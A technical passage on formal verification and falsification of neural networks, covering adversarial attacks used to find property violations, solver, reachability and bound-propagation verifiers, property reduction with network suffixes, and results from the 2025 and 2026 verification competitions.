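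The DNNF tool has since gained more attacks. Version 0.1.7, documented by Shriver and colleagues, can use PGD, FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack from the CleverHans library, as well as attacks from the Foolbox library. The tool also offers two methods that do not need the network's gradient. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted labels, and SPSA estimates a direction from the outputs at slightly altered inputs. In the sample run on a DroNet property, PGD found a violation in 0.69 seconds, and the whole run took 2.33 seconds.

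*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses DNNF on systems that combine software with physical processes. It trains a network on data, uses DNNF to reduce a reachability requirement to robustness problems, and searches for violations with the attacks FGSM, BIM, DeepFool or PGD. These are violations by the trained network, so if the network only approximates the system, the user still has to test them on the system itself.

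Another approach uses neither gradients nor a reduction to robustness. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) samples inputs and uses the property to direct the search. On most ACAS Xu problems with a violation, it was orders of magnitude faster than the verifiers nnenum and Neurify. Difficulty varied greatly between networks, even for the same property. The search succeeded in all 100 runs on one network, with a reported count of 36 samples, and in 96 of 100 runs on another, with a reported count of 69,740. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, and the paper left tests on image classifiers to future work.

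In the regular track of the 2025 competition, the black-box falsifier SobolBox found 317 violations, and the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, found 1,082. SobolBox entered nine benchmarks and α,β-CROWN entered all 16, so these totals are not a fair comparison of their ability to find violations. SobolBox isn't a reduction-based attack either, so its result doesn't show how an up-to-date version of DNNF would have performed. But the 2021 pattern, in which falsifiers found every violation that the verifiers found, does not hold for every pair of tools.

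The competition's benchmarks also leave out many easy violations. For a benchmark of small vision transformers, the designers discarded problems that a simple verifier could prove and problems on which PGD found a violation using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. For the power-grid benchmark, the designers adjusted the size of the input changes and the permitted violation by testing whether PGD could easily find a counterexample. Results on such benchmarks underestimate how useful an attack would be on a new, unfiltered property.

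Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples near the boundary that violated a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding, so they calculated the results twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, the organisers accepted more counterexamples, and 382 of SobolBox's "unsat" answers changed from correct to incorrect.

An attack on a reduced network is prone to the same problem, because it can stop as soon as s reaches 0, often at the edge of the violation region. Small rounding differences on other hardware can then turn the result into a non-violation. To make this less likely, a user can tighten the inequalities before building the suffix. For DroNet, the attack could search for S ≤ −5.01° and P ≤ 0.099. If it fails, the user can return to the original limits.

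### When an attack finds nothing

A failed attack leaves the property undecided, no matter how many restarts it used. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *SoundnessBench*. They built 26 networks, covering several architectures and activation functions, that contain 206 known but hidden counterexamples.

To hide the chosen counterexamples, Zhou and colleagues trained each network for two conflicting goals. It had to misclassify the counterexamples and correctly classify the altered inputs that adversarial attacks found during training. They aimed for only a small margin of misclassification, because a large one made the counterexamples easier to find. They also reused altered inputs from several recent rounds, since otherwise the network tended to lose its resistance to earlier ones. Afterwards, they removed every counterexample that a stronger attack could find.

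The resulting problems exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Verifiers often run an attack before attempting a proof, so an easy counterexample would have ended the test before the proof procedure started. A hidden counterexample meant that the procedure had to run and that any claim that the property held was certainly wrong.

These networks are deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often ordinary networks contain violations that attacks miss. They do show that a strong attack's failure to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists. Even after a thousand failed PGD runs on both disjuncts for DroNet, some frame might still make the drone turn sharply at high speed.

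## Comparison with direct verification

When an attack finds nothing, only a verifier can establish that the property holds. A verifier can work with a disjunct's inequalities directly, so it doesn't need a suffix. Constraint solvers add the inequalities to the equations that describe the network. Reachability tools compare them with the set of outputs the network can produce, and bound-propagation tools calculate whether the network can satisfy them.

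### Constraint solvers

Planet, Reluplex and Marabou give every unit in the network its own variable. Each linear layer becomes a set of equations, and each ReLU becomes a constraint that links its input to its output. The solver adds the disjunct's inequalities and looks for values that satisfy everything at once. If it finds them, the values of the input variables are a violation.

Reluplex modifies the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, so that it can handle ReLUs. Planet combines a linear-programming solver with a solver for Boolean logic, as Ehlers describes. The Boolean solver chooses phases for some of the ReLUs. The linear solver then checks whether the problem still has a solution with the triangle relaxation in place of the undecided ReLUs. If not, Planet records the conflicting phases so that the search never tries that combination again.

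Usually only a few phases cause the conflict. To find them, Planet adds a slack variable to each phase constraint. The variable measures how far a solution violates the constraint. Planet minimises a weighted sum of the slacks, then sets the largest slack to zero and repeats the calculation.

The property's inequalities can also help before the search starts. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and the outputs y₁ = x and y₂ = max(0, x). A violation requires y₁ ≤ −0.2 and y₂ ≥ 0.3. No input satisfies both, because y₂ is 0 whenever x is negative. But the triangle relaxation allows y₂ to be as large as (x + 1)/2, which is 0.4 at x = −0.2, so the linear program has a solution.

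Planet uses the linear program, including the property's inequalities, to tighten the bounds on every unit. Here x can be at most −0.2, so the ReLU must be flat and y₂ must be 0. This contradicts y₂ ≥ 0.3, which completes the proof without any search.

Another approach turns the whole problem into a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input v between l and u and output t, Bunel and colleagues give an encoding with a switch δ that is 0 or 1:

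t ≥ 0, t ≥ v, t ≤ u·δ and t ≤ v − l·(1 − δ).

The variable t must be 0 when δ is 0 and must equal v when δ is 1. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, these constraints reduce to the triangle relaxation. An ordinary mixed-integer solver can then add the disjunct's inequalities as constraints.

### Reachability tools

NNV and nnenum compute the set of outputs that the permitted inputs can produce, then check whether it overlaps the violating polytope. Both use star sets, which have the form

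c + Vλ, where Cλ ≤ d.

The vector c is the centre, the columns of V are directions, and the inequalities Cλ ≤ d limit how far the set extends in those directions. A linear layer changes c and V but not the inequalities. If a ReLU's input can have either sign, the exact method splits the set into two, one for each phase. An approximate method keeps a single set and adds the triangle relaxation's inequalities.

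At the output, the tool substitutes y = c + Vλ into the disjunct's inequalities Ay ≤ b. A linear program then decides whether any λ satisfies both lists of inequalities. Since the same λ determines the input, a solution from the exact method gives a real violation.

The network max(0, x₁ − x₂) from the section on the suffix violates its property if non-negative inputs that sum to at most 1 produce an output of at least 0.9. In the flat phase, the output is 0, so there are no violations. In the sloping phase, the condition x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.9 leaves a small triangle that contains every violation. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV can construct and display the complete set of counterexamples in this way, whereas an attack would return just one of these points.

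The approximate method can produce an overlap where no violation exists. In this example, it allows an output of 0.925 at the input (0.85, 0), although the true output is 0.85. An empty overlap still proves the property, because the approximate set contains every true output.

### Bound propagation

α,β-CROWN proves most properties by computing lower bounds on linear expressions of the outputs. For an inequality a·z ≤ b, where z contains the network's outputs and inputs, the useful expression is the excess a·z − b. If its lower bound is positive, no permitted input satisfies the inequality, and so none satisfies the disjunct.

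To find the bound, the tool works backwards from the outputs and replaces each ReLU with a straight line. If the ReLU's output t has a negative coefficient in the expression, the tool uses the top edge of the triangle as an upper bound. If the coefficient is positive, it uses a lower bound t ≥ αv, with any slope α from 0 to 1. These slopes are the α in the tool's name. At the input layer, the expression has become a linear function of the inputs. Its minimum over a box is easy to calculate, because each input can be set to one end of its range.

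For example, suppose y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) must stay below 1.2 on the unit square. A violation has y ≥ 1.2, so the excess is 1.2 − y. The ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, and the top edge of the triangle gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 1. The excess is therefore at least 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, which proves the property without splitting the ReLU.

If a bound is too loose, the tool uses branch and bound. It splits the input region or fixes a ReLU's phase, computes new bounds for each part, and discards any part where the violation is impossible. It stops when no parts remain, when it finds a violation, or when it runs out of time. α,β-CROWN runs these calculations on a GPU and adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bounds. For smaller networks, it can also use a mixed-integer solver.

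### Which tools accept an "or"

As Ehlers defines the problem, Planet takes a single list of inequalities that must all hold. Earlier work with Reluplex used separate queries. With both tools, the user therefore has to split the negated property into separate queries or build the "or" into the network.

Reachability and bound-propagation tools handle disjunctions better. A reachability tool can compute the output set once and compare it with each violating polytope. A bound-propagation tool can bound several expressions together. For example, proving a ten-class robustness property requires positive lower bounds on nine score differences, all of which can use the same bounds on the hidden units.

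Tools entered in the annual competition, including α,β-CROWN, NNV and nnenum, have to accept disjunctions in some form because the competition's specifications are ORs of ANDs. However, a tool can split such a file internally and run once for each disjunct instead of solving it as one problem.

Some current tools also handle relations between networks directly. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, which is based on a family of sets called zonotopes, added support for VNN-LIB 2.0 queries with several inputs or networks. PyRAT tracks how the values in one network depend on those in another. Otherwise, a user would have to merge the models to capture these dependencies.

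### The suffix in a linear program

A suffix can make a proof harder, depending on how the verifier computes its bounds. If the verifier solves the triangle relaxation as a linear program, a suffix that encodes a single disjunct does not make the proof harder.

Let R be the set of values z that the relaxation of the original network allows. A direct verifier checks whether any z in R satisfies a₁·z ≤ b₁, …, a_k·z ≤ b_k. If none does, the verifier has ruled out the disjunct.

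The reduced network has one more ReLU for each inequality. If tⱼ is the relaxed output of suffix unit j, the linear program is

minimise t₁ + … + t_k, where z is in R, tⱼ ≥ 0 and tⱼ ≥ aⱼ·z − bⱼ.

The triangle also puts an upper limit on each tⱼ, but this has no effect because the limit is never below the true ReLU output, and the minimisation lowers tⱼ to that output. The minimum is therefore the smallest possible total excess over all z in R. It is 0 if some z in R satisfies every inequality and positive otherwise, so the reduced proof succeeds exactly when the direct one does.

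The suffix uses network layers to perform the usual feasibility test for linear inequalities. To find a starting point for the simplex algorithm, a solver performs the same test by adding a slack variable to each inequality and minimising the sum of these variables.

A verifier can still lose something if it only minimises the score and never adds the condition for a violation to its constraints. In the example with y₁ = x and y₂ = max(0, x), the suffix score is

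s = max(0, y₁ + 0.2) + max(0, 0.3 − y₂).

The relaxation allows y₁ = −0.2 and y₂ = 0.4, so the minimum is 0 and the proof fails, as it did before Planet tightened its bounds. If the verifier adds s ≤ 0 to the linear program, both suffix units must output 0. This forces y₁ ≤ −0.2, which again shows that the ReLU in the original network is flat.

Bunel and colleagues note that branch and bound can make the same change. For each part of the problem, it can check whether the output can fall below zero, rather than compute the lowest possible output.

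With several disjuncts, the equivalence holds for each reduced problem separately, but not always for a merged query.

### The suffix in bound propagation

A bound-propagation tool uses one line as the lower bound for each ReLU, so the effect of the suffix depends on which line it uses. For example, a network's outputs might always satisfy y₂ = −y₁, with y₁ between −1 and 1. A violation requires both outputs to be at most −0.1, which is impossible because they cannot both be negative.

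Bounding each inequality separately doesn't prove the property, because y₁ + 0.1 and y₂ + 0.1 can each be as low as −0.9. But their sum is always y₁ + y₂ + 0.2 = 0.2. In a violation, neither expression would be positive, so their sum couldn't be positive. A lower bound of 0.2 on the sum therefore proves the property.

The suffix adds the two excesses after passing each through a ReLU:

s = max(0, y₁ + 0.1) + max(0, y₂ + 0.1).

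With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the lower bounds on these ReLUs, the tool obtains

s ≥ α₁(y₁ + 0.1) + α₂(−y₁ + 0.1),

and the minimum of the right-hand side is 0.1(α₁ + α₂) − |α₁ − α₂|. The choice of slopes decides whether the proof succeeds.

| α₁ | α₂ | Lower bound on s | Proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | −0.9 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 | No |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | Yes |

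When both slopes are 1, the suffix yields a proof that separate bounds miss, but when both are 0, it loses the relationship between the outputs. Plain interval arithmetic also loses this relationship, because it only establishes that each ReLU's output is at least 0.

A common rule sets the slope to 1 if the ReLU's input can go further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower and upper lines. In the example, each input ranges from −0.9 to 1.1, so both slopes are 1 and the proof succeeds.

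But the rule can also produce poor slopes. Suppose a violation instead requires y₁ ≤ −0.3 and y₂ ≤ 0.1. This is impossible too, because y₂ ≤ 0.1 means y₁ ≥ −0.1. The first excess ranges from −0.7 to 1.3 and gets a slope of 1, while the second ranges from −1.1 to 0.9 and gets a slope of 0. The resulting bound is −0.7, whereas two slopes of 1 would again give 0.2.

The suffix can even prevent a proof that is immediate with separate bounds. Suppose DroNet's collision probability is at least 0.15 for all frames close to an image. The lower bound on P − 0.1 is then 0.05, which proves that the steering rule never applies to those frames. But the left-steering score also contains max(0, S + 5). If the tool can only establish that S lies between −45 and 55 degrees, S + 5 ranges from −40 to 60, and the slope rule gives a slope of 1. The lower bound on the score can then fall as low as 0.05 − 40 =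 −39.95. With a slope of 0, it would be 0.05, and the proof would still succeed.

Optimising the slopes solves both problems. In the modified example, raising α₂ from 0 increases the bound, which becomes positive once α₂ exceeds about 0.78. For DroNet, lowering the slope of the steering unit to 0 restores the proof. If the relaxation R of the original network is a fixed polytope, the best suffix slopes give the same bound as the linear program, by linear programming duality. The slopes then combine inequalities into a contradiction, as the multipliers in Farkas's lemma do.

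A direct verifier can get the same benefit without a suffix by optimising non-negative weights for the inequalities and bounding their weighted sum. But with the suffix, a tool that already optimises ReLU slopes needs no extra code to do this.

Branching can also make up for a poor bound. In the original example, a direct verifier can split the range of y₁ at 0. In the upper half, y₁ + 0.1 is at least 0.1, and in the lower half, y₂ + 0.1 is at least 0.1, so one split completes the proof.

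Splitting a suffix unit may be less efficient. If y₁ + 0.1 is at most 0, then y₂ + 0.1 is at least 0.2, which settles that case. But if y₁ + 0.1 is at least 0 and the other unit still has a slope of 0, the lower bound on the score is 0. The bound must be positive, so the tool must also split the other suffix unit.

A tool can also lose precision where the suffix joins the network. Suppose the last layer produces y₁ = h and y₂ = h from a hidden value h between 0 and 1, and a suffix unit computes y₁ − y₂. A tool that computes intervals layer by layer bounds this difference between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Both layers are linear here, so combining their weights into one layer avoids the loss. DNNV can combine consecutive fully connected layers this way.

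### What the DNNV study measured

A tool that accepts only robustness properties may be unable to check other properties unless they are first reduced to robustness problems. Shriver and colleagues examined how often their framework let a verifier run on an existing benchmark. They combined 13 verifiers with 19 benchmarks to get 247 pairs, then excluded 24 because the verifier could not handle the activation functions in some of the benchmark's networks.

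Of the remaining 223 pairs, 68 were supported without DNNV and 166 with it, an increase from 30% to 74%. Planet's supported benchmarks rose from five to 16, and nnenum's from one to 13. A pair counted as supported if the verifier could run on the benchmark, whether or not it could solve the problems in time.

Property reduction was only one of the causes. DNNV also translates file formats and simplifies networks, for example by merging batch normalisation, a rescaling step, into the layer before it. This let Neurify and Marabou run on networks with batch normalisation, which they did not support. DNNV could read 31 types of ONNX operation, while nnenum supported 15 and Marabou 12.

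At least 12 of the 19 benchmarks consisted entirely of local robustness properties, which many of the verifiers could already check in principle. Several of these benchmarks stored their networks in a custom text format and had their properties written into the code of one verifier. Translating these benchmarks could therefore be enough to make them available to other tools.

Reduction was necessary in other cases. The TwinStream benchmark requires a network's single output to be positive, but MIPVerify accepts only robustness properties. DNNV made the benchmark available to every verifier in the study, so MIPVerify must have received a reduced version. Shriver and colleagues report only the combined gain from reduction and the other two steps, so measuring reduction's contribution would require repeating the count with only reduction switched off.

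DNNV also could not run some problems that verifiers could handle directly. Planet and two related tools could run the collision-detection benchmark in its original format, but DNNV could not, because ONNX had no suitable way to represent one of the network's max-pooling operations.

Reduction mainly saved programming effort. Connecting all 13 verifiers to DNNV took about 2,000 lines of code, from 89 lines for the simplest to 437 for Planet. Each verifier needed to support only one type of property, and the shared reduction code handled the rest.

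### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

There has been less reason to use reduction since 2021, because competition tools now accept a common property format and many more kinds of network. α,β-CROWN, for example, supports convolutions, residual connections, transformers and several activation functions besides ReLU. It won the regular track in 2025 and 2026. Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools were converging on GPU-based bound propagation with branch and bound, and Ladner and colleagues reached the same conclusion a year later.

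The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The organisers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. They scaled each tool's result on a benchmark against the best tool's result, for a maximum of 100 points per benchmark. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, followed by PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

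| Tool in 2026 | Main approach | Violations found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation with branch and bound | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | Several methods, including GPU branch and bound | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with branch and bound | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | Logic-based search with network bounds | 998 | 1,639 |
| NNV | Star sets | 963 | 1,028 |
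| SuperSimple | Attack, then bounds without splitting | 1,007 | 544 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 695 | 683 |

These totals depend on how many benchmarks a tool entered. nnenum entered 13, while α,β-CROWN entered all 24. The totals also give more weight to large benchmarks, whereas the official score treats all benchmarks equally. The safeNLP benchmark of sentence classifiers had 1,080 problems, almost a third of the total, while the cersyve benchmark of control systems had only 12. In the official score, one cersyve problem could therefore be worth more than eight points, compared with less than a tenth of a point for a safeNLP problem.

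The 2026 organisers also changed how they judged borderline counterexamples. The input had to meet its constraints exactly, but a tool still received full points if the output missed the violation condition by no more than 10⁻⁴. The organisers did not use such a result to penalise another tool for answering "unsat". Ladner and colleagues explain that tolerances in earlier contests could make two contradictory answers both count as correct.

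The extended track held six benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted for. Four were available only in VNN-LIB 2.0, including two ACAS Xu benchmarks, "isomorphic" and "monotonic", with 50 problems each. α,β-CROWN had the best score on all six.

Even α,β-CROWN, the best direct verifier, leaves many ordinary robustness problems unsolved. To build one of the 2026 benchmarks, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, 2,994 timed out, including 14% of those for the worst of the six networks. Each disjunct of such a property has only one output inequality, so the difficulty comes from the original network, not from how the property is expressed.

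A global property such as DroNet's steering rule is probably even harder to verify, because it lets all 40,000 pixels vary over their full range, while the global properties in the cersyve benchmark involve at most six inputs. A current verifier can load a network like DroNet but may be unable to prove the rule.

### Attack first, then prove

Many direct verifiers also use attacks. NNV starts by running the network on a fixed number of sample inputs. If none violates the property, it computes an approximate output set, then a more precise one, and finally the exact set where feasible. It stops as soon as one of these sets is enough to prove the property. SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then tries to prove the property, first with fixed slopes and then with optimised ones.

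Trying an attack before a proof makes sense because an attack usually takes much less computation. The competition awarded no bonus for speed, so spending a few seconds on an attack lowered a tool's score only if the proof then ran out of time. A tool can also run both at once.

SuperSimple, whose "sat" answers all come from PGD, found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN. It proved only 544 properties, 27% as many. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and entered fewer benchmarks. On these problems, advanced verification methods added far more proofs than violations. This supports Shriver and colleagues' decision to use attacks for falsification, but PGD did not need a reduced network here because it could search for a violation of the competition's original specification.

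### Reduced networks in the contest

The 2026 contest included one tool based on property reduction, an early version of Agate, entered by David Shriver, the lead developer of DNNF and DNNV. Agate converts the network and its specification into a single model, much as DNNF does, but merges all the disjuncts. It then runs an adversarial attack in parallel with a complete verifier that uses interval arithmetic and splits the input region.

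Agate proved 254 properties but finished last with a score of 0. The organisers recorded 955 of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. According to Agate's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. Its parser also did not support strict inequalities, and the tool could not run some network operations. The result is therefore weak evidence about reduction. Even without these faults, Agate would have competed poorly with α,β-CROWN because it uses simple interval bounds, regardless of how the properties were encoded.

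Neither contest isolates the effect of the encoding, because the tools differed in many other ways. The DNNV study and the DNNF experiment also did not run the same verifier on direct and reduced versions of the same problem. A test that did would need to keep the bounding method, branching rule and time limit fixed, and record the number of splits as well as proofs. It should include disjuncts with several inequalities, since the suffix has little to combine when there is only one.

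Logically equivalent verification problems can differ in difficulty, as shown by the ReluSplitter benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe. ReluSplitter takes a network and a property and produces an equivalent network on which the property is harder to verify. It replaces ReLUs whose phase is fixed throughout the input region with ReLUs that can take either phase. A suffix doesn't change the original ReLUs, but it can add one ReLU that can take either phase for every inequality in the disjunct.
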